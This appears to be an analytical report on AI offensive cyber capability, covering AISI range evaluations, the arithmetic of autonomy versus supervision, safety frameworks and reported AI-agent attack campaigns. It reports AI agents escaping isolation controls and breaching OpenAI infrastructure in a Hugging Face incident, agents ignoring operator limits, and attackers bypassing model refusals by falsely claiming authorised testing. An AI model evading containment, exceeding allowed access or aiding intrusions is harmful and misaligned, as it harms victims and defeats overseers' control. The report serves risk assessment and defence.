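The second experiment covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of some 7,000 points where outside data enters a program. The researchers graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 got above level 2 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. Even the stronger model produced far more minor crashes than takeovers, but ten takeovers of up-to-date software would be plenty for an attacker.

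The October 2026 flaws in PHP, which runs around 70% of websites, were a very public test of this gap. Researchers at the security company Calif had found the flaws in August, and the press named them PHP2Shell. Accounts of AI's part in the discovery differ. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a human decided where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says that Calif combined AI tools with human expertise, and that OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently. It also says that people identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. If so, AI's main contribution was to make a known weakness exploitable.

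PHP's maintainers published the fix on 21 October, after details had leaked. Hundreds of non-working exploits then appeared online. Google's analysts complained of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't", according to Help Net Security, and defenders had to check each one. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that non-working samples were already circulating before the fix.

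Simply copying an exploit and running it was unlikely to work on these flaws, because an attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP on the target, according to Tom's Hardware. A model can easily write code that looks like an exploit and is labeled as one, but getting it to work means running it against the right version, reading the failure and trying again. Whoever posted those hundreds of exploits had evidently skipped that testing or given up on it.

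Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI search company Perplexity, caught a working exploit on a honeypot, a decoy server that defenders set up to attract attacks. The attackers read data from the server's memory and used it to run a command. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* quotes another security specialist, Jamieson O'Reilly, who says the honeypots gave attackers favourable conditions but showed that the method works. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro counted millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

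The ratio of those two numbers is not a success rate, because a single bad script can account for a million attempts and victims often discover a break-in weeks or months later. The hundreds of failures are also a skewed sample, since people with working exploits have good reasons not to post them. Still, the failures show that the number of exploits AI produces is a poor measure of what attackers can do with it.

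### Doubling times

Counts of flaws depend heavily on where people look, so researchers also give different models the same tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its collection. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

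In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is not quite threefold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

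The estimate is rough at the top end. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests were too easy to measure it properly. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the estimate understates what the models can do. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a figure.

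The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The research firm Lyptus, working with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both groups find that the pace has sped up and that doubling takes about half a year or less.

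### Simulated networks

Most short tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion needs many in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. In May a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 had given 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber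 evaluation*. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it had improved because no model had solved that range before.

The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts. The designers also planted a route to the database, so there was always one to find. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

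The next major result addressed some of these objections. AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with no planted route, stronger access controls and automatic protection on the machines. The agent had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

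The models succeeded 23 times out of 23, which is unlikely to be luck. Their approach was close to research. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this approach on its earlier ranges.

However, the test was easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines. They still had no login credentials, but starting inside a network is quite different from breaking into one, as Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons and disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Nobody was watching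 the alerts, so the result doesn't show whether the models could get past a competent security team, which might have cut them off hours before they finished.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, makes the same point. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

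Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. That may be a little early for long attacks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two leading open-weight models AISI tested in the summer of 2026 trailed the best models by four to five months on short tasks and by more on the ranges. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, did about as well on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

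## Why autonomy and capability are different risks

Tests on simulated networks measure what a model can do once someone has started it and told it what to attack. The harm from a real attack also depends on who makes the decisions during it. Capability mostly determines which systems an attacker can get into, while autonomy mostly determines how far the attack goes before a person looks at it and whether anyone can stop it.

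### Four combinations

Both properties come in degrees, so the table shows four corners rather than four kinds of attacker.

| | Little capability | Much capability |
|---|---|---|
| Much autonomy | A worm with a fixed set of attacks does shallow damage to every machine that has the right flaw, and is hard to call back. | A strong agent left alone can get deep into well-maintained systems, including some that nobody chose, before anyone notices. |
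| Little autonomy | A novice with a downloaded scanner mostly fails, and mainly harms badly maintained servers. | An expert with good tools steals from, spies on or extorts a few chosen victims. |

The novice might find Dunmore Joinery's server, run an exploit meant for another version of its software, and give up. A worm carrying the right exploit would get in simply because the server responded. The worm might only slow the company's machines down, but it would do the same to every firm that had put off the same update.

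An expert might break into a firm of fourteen joiners even after it had installed a security fix, but experts have limited time, and such a small firm is rarely worth a week of it. A capable agent that works without human direction removes that protection, because no expert has to spend the week.

The intrusion into Hugging Face combined high autonomy with high capability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents got around their isolation controls and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A human expert can do equally serious damage, but in that case at least one person knows about the attack and has chosen the victim.

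### The arithmetic of a long attack

People can help an attack continue when the agent gets stuck. Researchers can use The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, to estimate how much that help matters.

If the attack's 32 steps are independent and nobody repairs a failure, an agent that completes each step with probability p completes the whole attack with probability p³². Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts, and a 30% success rate requires p to be about 96.3%. The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10, which requires about 98.4%. Under these assumptions, a gain of about two percentage points on each step is enough to double the success rate of the whole attack.

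If a person watches the agent and repairs half its failures, the chance of failing at a step in the first case falls from 3.7% to about 1.85%, and the chance of finishing rises from 30% to 55%. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger agent.

| Success with nobody helping | Success per step | Success if a person repairs half the failures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.6% | 11% | 10 points |
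| 30% | 96.3% | 55% | 25 points |
| 60% | 98.4% | 78% | 18 points |
| 90% | 99.7% | 95% | 5 points |

When failures are rare, p³² is close to e raised to the power −32(1 − p), so halving the failure rate halves the exponent, which is the same as taking the square root of the overall success rate. A success rate of 0.30 therefore rises to about 0.55.

Human direction therefore makes up for missing capability, and it helps less as capability grows. A person multiplies the weakest agent's chance of success by about 11 and the strongest agent's by only 1.05, and this factor falls with every row of the table. In percentage points, the gain is largest for an agent that would succeed about a quarter of the time alone, and it is smaller for weaker agents because they make too many mistakes. The agent in the first row would fail at about four of the 32 steps, so a person who fixes half of its mistakes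 will usually still leave one that ends the attack.

The model is crude but fits AISI's data fairly well. An agent with a 96.3% chance of success at each step should complete about 18 steps on average before it fails or finishes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 over ten attempts, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance.

The most doubtful assumption is that steps succeed or fail independently. An agent that settles on a good plan early will probably do well at many later steps, while one that misunderstands the network will do badly at many of them. Suppose half of all runs go perfectly, and in the other half each step succeeds 92.6% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 96.3%, but about 54% of runs now reach the end. When successes cluster like this, multiplying the average rate across steps underestimates the chance that a long attack succeeds.

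Retries matter even more. If an agent could repeat each failed step once, with an independent chance of success, the 30% would rise to about 96%, and a human helper would be almost redundant. But AISI's agents could already retry within a run, and the 3.7% counts only the failures that remained, which are probably ones that retrying rarely fixes.

An attacker can also restart the whole attack. Three independent runs with a 30% chance of success each give a 66% chance that at least one succeeds, which is better than one supervised run at 55%. This works if the failures are due to chance, but if the network requires something the agent cannot do, every run will fail. On a real network, a failed run may also lock an account or alert the staff, which makes the next run harder.

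The model's assumptions about the person are also optimistic. It assumes that they notice the failure and know what to do about it, but someone who approves the agent's work without checking it won't repair anything.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Machines were already finding, exploiting and patching flaws without human help in 2016, before useful language models existed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August that year. Seven systems competed in the final, from an initial field of more than 100 teams. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove them by attacking its opponents and patch its own copies.

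The people who had built the systems watched the Cyber Grand Challenge final from a lounge beside the stage, "helpless to intervene", according to Communications of the ACM. An air gap separated the machines from every other network, and the only data link across it was a robot that changed Blu-ray discs. Lunge Technology's archive of the final, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

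The systems wrote 421 pieces of security software and found flaws that the designers had not planted. One demonstrated a version of a difficult bug in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers on why automatic tools could not find that bug. Six of the seven systems patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

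The winner, Mayhem, also showed the harm in having nobody to repair a failure. TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* describes how it crashed, did nothing for most of the last part of the contest, and then recovered for no obvious reason. A person could presumably have restarted it. Mayhem still won, by 270,042 points to 262,036, because it had done well before the crash and the field was close.

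Mayhem then competed against some of the world's best human teams in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Players in these contests score points by breaking into specially prepared programs. Mike Walker, who ran the Grand Challenge, predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016), and Mayhem finished last of 15.

Mayhem needed no human direction in either contest, so autonomy does not explain why it finished first in one and last in the other. It was capable enough to beat other machines in an environment built for machines, but not to beat human experts. The Grand Challenge put no outsider at risk because DARPA had supplied the targets and sealed the network. Even a fully autonomous and reasonably capable system can be safe if it cannot reach anyone else's computers.

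### Agents with and without human help

Two more recent experiments gave agents and people the same task. The first, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and had an AI assistant running on Claude models. The researchers also gave the challenges to four agents with no human help, each running on three of the same models.

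The best agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It took about four hours and cost less than $100. The same agent, with the same autonomy, scored only 1,100 points when its model, Sonnet 4.5, was replaced with the much weaker Haiku 3.5.

The agent did better with slightly less autonomy. Its developers gave it occasional hints on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it first. One of the two involved a program that needed a screen, but the agent had only a command line and had used up its whole budget trying to make the program run. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested searching the code more widely.

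Two repairs out of five is 40%, close to the 50% used in the calculation. At 40%, the attack's chance of success would rise from 30% to 49% instead of 55%. The comparison is loose because these were whole challenges rather than steps in a chain. The helpers had also built the agent and knew in advance where it had failed, so a stranger would probably have repaired less.

When the contestants used AI themselves, they technically approved every action, but for much of the contest they did little more than relay commands and output between the model and the computer. Before the contest, most said that they preferred to understand a command before running it. In practice, the median time between the assistant suggesting something and the user replying with the output was 23 seconds, and users rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions after looking at them.

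Novices who kept resubmitting a whole challenge succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. Some of the gap exists because people tend to resubmit the challenges they are stuck on, but the result is another reason to doubt that repeated attempts are independent.

The comparison with the agents does not separate human teams that used AI from any that did not, so it gives no score for people without AI. The second experiment comes closer to providing one, and it used a real network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) hired ten professionals to look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers set several agents the same task, including ARTEMIS, which they had built. Serious flaws and technically difficult ones earned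 higher scores.

The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second, with 95.2 points to the top professional's 111.4. It submitted 11 findings, of which 82% were valid. The other configuration, which used a different set of models, also submitted 11, but only 55% were valid. Most of the agents built outside the team did worse than nearly all the professionals. Three of these agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

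ARTEMIS and the professionals made different mistakes. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned "200 OK". The server had only sent it back to the login page, which would have been obvious to anyone looking at a browser window. Retrying does not help with an error like that, since the agent does not detect that it failed. However, ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that none of the professionals did. Modern browsers would not open the server's page, and the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

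The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about four vulnerabilities that the professionals had found and it had missed. With the strongest hints, it found three of the four. When told only which machine to examine, it found one. Across all the hint levels it found each of the four at least once, so Lin and colleagues conclude that it struggled mainly to recognise what to look for, not to carry out the attack. This result is useful for deciding which part of an attack to automate, although ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each combination of vulnerability and hint level.

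The conditions were also easier than in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched the agents throughout and could end a session, so the agents chose their own steps but did not run unattended.

Neither experiment randomly assigned the same people to work with and without an agent, which would be the cleanest way to measure what human direction adds. If the arithmetic is right, hints should help the models of late 2026 less than they helped the models tested, but both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results can't confirm this.

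### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have had to decide whether autonomy or capability should trigger extra precautions. Their safety frameworks require stronger safeguards for models that reach set capability thresholds.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, had separate thresholds for cyber autonomy and for help to human attackers. The current version, 3.1 (2026), has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means improvement over what attackers could do without generative AI. Agency is now one of several general abilities that Google considers in any risk assessment.

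An accident like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which no one intended the attack and the model was still in testing, would fit poorly under Google's merged threshold. Google places the threshold under "misuse", which it defines as people using a model to cause harm, and the threshold requires safeguards on use only when Google releases the model outside the company. There is still a reasonable case for merging the two risks, because a company that suffers a break-in loses the same data whether the model worked alone or advised someone, and automation itself helps an attacker.

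Another Google threshold might cover such an accident. It applies to models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control, and it extends to high-risk use inside Google. But it depends on whether a model can evade oversight, and an agent could attack the wrong company without being especially stealthy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical." A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model opens new ones, according to the 2025 news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models and already during development for Critical models.

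In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical cyber level for the first time. *Path to Astra* explains that, given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This description sets a high bar for capability but a much lower one for autonomy. The operators of GTG-1002 did not guide each step either, and intervened only at a few major decisions.

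Requiring both capability and autonomy could also leave a gap. Under this wording, a model that found equally good exploits but needed human prompting at every step would not qualify, even though it would be very useful to a skilled attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out a similar problem with the High level, which requires "automating", because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything.

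Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, puts human attackers first. It describes the danger as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by making attacks easier for malicious people or increasing the impact they can achieve. A model could pose a serious danger by that description without meeting the Critical definition.

When the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it published safeguards for research, internal use and release, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and monitoring stops the work automatically if a model gets online. These measures limit what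 a model can do unsupervised, however capable it is, so they address what went wrong in July more directly than a capability threshold does.

### Harm with only one of the two

Autonomy can add risk even when a program has little capability. To do harm, the program must be able to get into some machines, but a person can supply the attacks in advance. The Morris worm carried only a few attacks that its author had prepared, and they were enough for it to get out of his control. Many machines still go unpatched for weeks, so a fixed exploit would have plenty of targets today.

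The claim holds better for well-protected systems. A worm with one old exploit can't break into a server that has been patched against it, no matter how autonomous it is or how many times it tries.

A capable model can be dangerous even when people supervise it. Human oversight is a standard safety measure, but it prevents harm only when the overseer wants to prevent it. The operators of GTG-1002 checked Claude's work, and their supervision made the attack better. In the arithmetic above, an attacker who supervises the model raises the chance of success from 30% to 55%.

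A strong model can help skilled people find and exploit many vulnerabilities. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for this work, to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These are OpenAI's figures, reported by Mehraj in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, and they don't separate the researchers' contribution from the model's. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of vetted customers, a precaution that would make little sense if human direction were enough to make it safe.

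## Unattended attacks: what changes in speed, cost and number of targets

The usual argument that unattended attacks add risk of their own is about labour:

1. Attackers have too few skilled people to treat many targets individually.
2. Agents remove that limit.
3. Defenders cannot speed up by as much.
4. So unattended attacks raise the risk above the level that human-directed attacks already pose.

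An agent can do an expert's work while a person still approves the main steps. If an attacker who works this way reaches as many victims as one who leaves the agent unattended, the extra risk comes from what the agent can do, and the lack of supervision adds little. Separating the two effects requires knowing how much time and money an attacker saves by having the agent do the work, and how much more by also letting it make the decisions.

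### The shortage of skilled attackers

The need for labour limited only some kinds of attack. A worm with a fixed exploit does the same thing to every machine it reaches, and its author does no extra work per victim. Attackers needed skilled people to tailor an attack to one target, for example by studying a company's network and working out a route through it.

ARTEX, an open-source harness for penetration testing that appeared in July 2026, works with whichever model the user connects. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. The 37-fold difference probably overstates the gain, since an agent may try many commands that an expert would skip.

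Meyers was describing Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. CrowdStrike told reporters that about 140 were compromised, but its report confirms activity after a break-in at only nine. The company has "moderate confidence" in the evidence for some of the 140, so the true figure could be well below 140.

The shortage affects some attackers more than others. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that government-backed groups keep an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI lowers the cost of work for which a small gang might have needed a specialist. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who lacked such specialist skills. He was using a copy of Claude Code stolen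 from a software developer and had other stolen copies in storage. When the agent did not readily comply, he usually claimed to be doing an authorised security exercise. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, also found that attackers often got past a model's refusals simply by claiming to own the equipment.

Fourteen companies is a lot for a beginner to break into, but that number doesn't measure how much damage he was able to do in each.

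### What a breach costs

The best evidence on cost comes from a campaign that a researcher watched as it ran. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found criminals using about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several agents. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters story from October 2026, describes the most prolific of them. Starting on 25 September, his agents targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, following instructions that totalled fewer than 100 Chinese characters.

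In less than a month, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100, including ones belonging to the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of probing. Fagerland estimated that using the model cost roughly $5,000, or about $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. The success rate was a little over 8%. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* gives a typical rate of around 10% for the AI hacking tools that NorForge follows, so this campaign's rate was not unusually high. The cost is less certain because, as TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes, it is an estimate and nobody has seen the bill.

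An attempt is worth making if the chance of success times the value of a breach exceeds the cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs $4.17 and has an 8.3% chance of success, a breach must be worth more than about $50. To see how much of that low threshold is due to the absence of a person, suppose the attacker values his time at $30 an hour and every version of the campaign breaches the same 100 sites.

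| How the campaign runs | Hours of human work | Total cost | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does everything, at 23 hours a site | 27,600 | $828,000 | $8,280 |
| Agents do the work, and a person makes five five-minute reviews per site | 500 | $20,000 | $200 |
| Agents do the work, and a person spends one minute approving each site | 20 | $5,600 | $56 |
| Agents work unattended | almost none | $5,000 | $50 |

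Only the last row comes from the campaign. The first row is certainly too high, since a person would give up on most sites long before the twenty-third hour. At one hour per site, doing the work by hand would cost $36,000, or $360 per breach if it still produced 100 breaches, but a person who gave up that quickly would surely breach fewer sites.

Most of the saving comes from having agents do the work. Removing close supervision lowers the cost per target from $200 to $50, but removing a quick glance at each target saves almost nothing. Suppose access to Dunmore Joinery's server, with its customer list, would sell for $120. No expert would spend a day on that. An attacker who reviewed his agents' work five times per victim would lose money, but one who left them alone would make a profit. Leaving agents unsupervised therefore makes it profitable to attack targets worth between $50 and $200,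 which probably include a great many firms like Dunmore. More valuable targets are profitable for agents to attack even under close supervision.

Supervision should also improve the success rate, an effect the table leaves out. Under the assumptions used earlier for AISI's simulated network, a person who repairs half the failures raises the chance of success to its square root, from 8.3% to about 29%. That would mean about 350 breaches for $20,000, or $58 each, which is three and a half times as many as the unattended attacker gets, at nearly the same cost per breach. This overstates the benefit of supervision, because many of the 1,100 sites that were not breached probably had no flaw the agents could use. Even so, leaving the agents alone is not clearly more profitable for an attacker with time to spare.

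The price of a breach also excludes the work of making money from it. Reuters could not establish how much data the Cairn attacker took, if any. Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site carried only product support information. An attacker who gets nothing to sell loses the $50 spent on the breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that one suspected attacker, who had used ARTEX against South Korean financial firms, asked Claude to help him find Telegram groups that might buy the data.

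Attackers may be using somebody else's money to pay for models. Help Net Security reports cases from Mandiant in which intruders ran up model charges of more than $100,000 in a day on a victim's account. Stolen access sells for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy machines recorded ARTEX agents in a scheme that used stolen keys to pay for models that searched for more keys.

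Well-defended targets cost more to attack. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents took in roughly 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost from $140 to $35,000 at those underground prices. A group that runs models on its own machines might pay much less, but $50 is not a reliable estimate of the cost of attacking a foreign ministry.

### How quickly the attacks run

Google's November 2026 report covers speed as well as cost, since exploit_agent continuously watched popular web applications for new patches to turn into attacks. It could use several models, some hosted and some running locally. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells.

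Google calls this the first such pipeline without a human in the loop. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* that Google vice-president Sandra Joyce had said in April that fully agentic mass attacks were not yet widely observed. "First" is best read as the first that Google identified, since Fagerland had described intrusions carried out from start to finish without human intervention a few weeks earlier. Google's own staff also disagreed. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google analyst Rohit Nambiar, discussing the Vapor Panda campaign, said there was no evidence of fully autonomous hacking yet.

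Google has not published a victim count or a timeline for exploit_agent, so the campaign that GreyNoise investigated is more useful for measuring speed. In that campaign, an operator who probably spoke Russian used hundreds of agents to attack PaperCut, software for managing office printing. The agents ran a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex harness.

PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August. The operator created an empty workspace on the afternoon of 31 August. His agents compared the old and new versions of the program, wrote exploits and built a small practice network to test them on. They got into a real server in Australia just under four hours after the start, and about two hours later they had full control of that victim's network. The main campaign began the next morning and hit 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, the agents had got into at least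 440 servers at 395 identified organisations.

The timeline also shows how long a human check delayed this attacker. At 16:04 the system asked the operator for permission to continue, and the next recorded step came less than five minutes later. If that was the only wait, removing it would have shortened the four hours by about 2%. Nobody could have approved the 11 break-ins in the first 26 seconds one at a time. But even if the operator had spent a minute approving each of the 395 victims, the campaign would have taken under seven hours instead of four.

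The agents did the work of breaking in, but the operator's time limited what happened afterwards. They took passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full control at only 12 organisations, which took between 5 and 144 minutes each. Attacks on other victims stalled for days because the operator had not followed up. An operator who let the agents continue on their own could remove this limit too, which could add a lot to the harm.

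It also made the agents less reliable at following the operator's instructions. He had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, yet 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list. GreyNoise does not know why the agents deviated.

Other attacks were similarly fast. In the credential theft described in Google's September report, a criminal took over an organisation's cloud account and gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared agent instructions. He planned, built and launched the operation in under six hours. The FBI warned on 13 November that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. These times are hard to compare because they are measured from different starting points. In a cloud attack that Sysdig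 observed in November 2025, the intruder went from first access to administrator privileges in less than ten minutes, but already had a working key.

News reports of the FBI alert are also inconsistent. The alert covers an attack on ConnectWise, whose backup service many other companies use. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports attempted sign-ins to that many. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* also describes the 2,250 as attempts, and adds that the security company Huntress found at least 162 accounts compromised. For actual break-ins, 162 is the safer figure to use.

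### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders install patches slowly, taking a median of 43 days in Verizon's study. How much faster attacks increase their risk depends on how often they patch. The table gives the chance that a firm is still vulnerable when the attack starts, assuming that it installs all fixes on a regular schedule and that a new fix appears at a random point in that schedule.

| The firm patches | Attack 30 days after the fix | 4 days after | 1 day after | 4 hours after |
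|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 0% | 87% | 97% | 99% |
| Every 7 days | 0% | 43% | 86% | 98% |
| Every day | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The PaperCut campaign started four days after the advisory. Pat visits Dunmore once a month, so the firm would probably have been exposed anyway, and an attack within four hours would hardly have made things worse. Attacks that fast mainly hurt firms that patch often. A firm that patches every week would be more than twice as likely to be exposed when an attack started after four hours as when it started after four days.

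Some attackers were exploiting new flaws within a day of disclosure before agents were common. Two Chinese-linked groups did so in December 2025 with React2Shell, a serious flaw in a popular web framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* cites CrowdStrike's finding that, in the first half of 2026, 88% of intrusions that exploited a publicly disclosed flaw came within 48 hours of its disclosure. CrowdStrike considers these patterns older than the use of the strongest AI models in vulnerability research. Agents may let attackers move just as fast on flaws that were not worth an expert's time, but the figures do not count those flaws separately.

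Some defences, such as limits on requests per account, work without anyone having to react to an attack, but an agent can get around them. In late October and early November 2026, an agent running on Cairn spent two weeks trying to steal cloud credentials from Perplexity. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, or about 60 a second. Whenever it reached the limit for one account, it switched to a new one. It used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxies, which disguise where requests come from, so no single account revealed the whole search.

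The agent tried several ways to trick Perplexity's link-fetching feature into opening an address inside the company's own network. All of them failed because the software checked the real address as it made each connection. This check was already in place and ran without human involvement, so making more attempts did not help the agent. Related attacks did obtain cloud credentials from two other companies. In the PaperCut campaign, a Cloudflare web filter stopped the attackers in at least one case.

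Defenders also use agents. Perplexity's agent platform first flagged the suspicious accounts. iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation* describes how, in 2025, Google's agent found a flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers knew about, and SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Google Cloud is now previewing an agent that turns reports of new attacks into detection rules for a customer's systems. The company sells these products, so some scepticism about the urgency is fair.

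Fagerland advises companies to run the same kinds of agents against everything they have online. If an attempt on somebody else's website costs $4, an owner could test their own site every week for a little over $200 a year. The owner can also give the agent the source code and ask staff not to block it.

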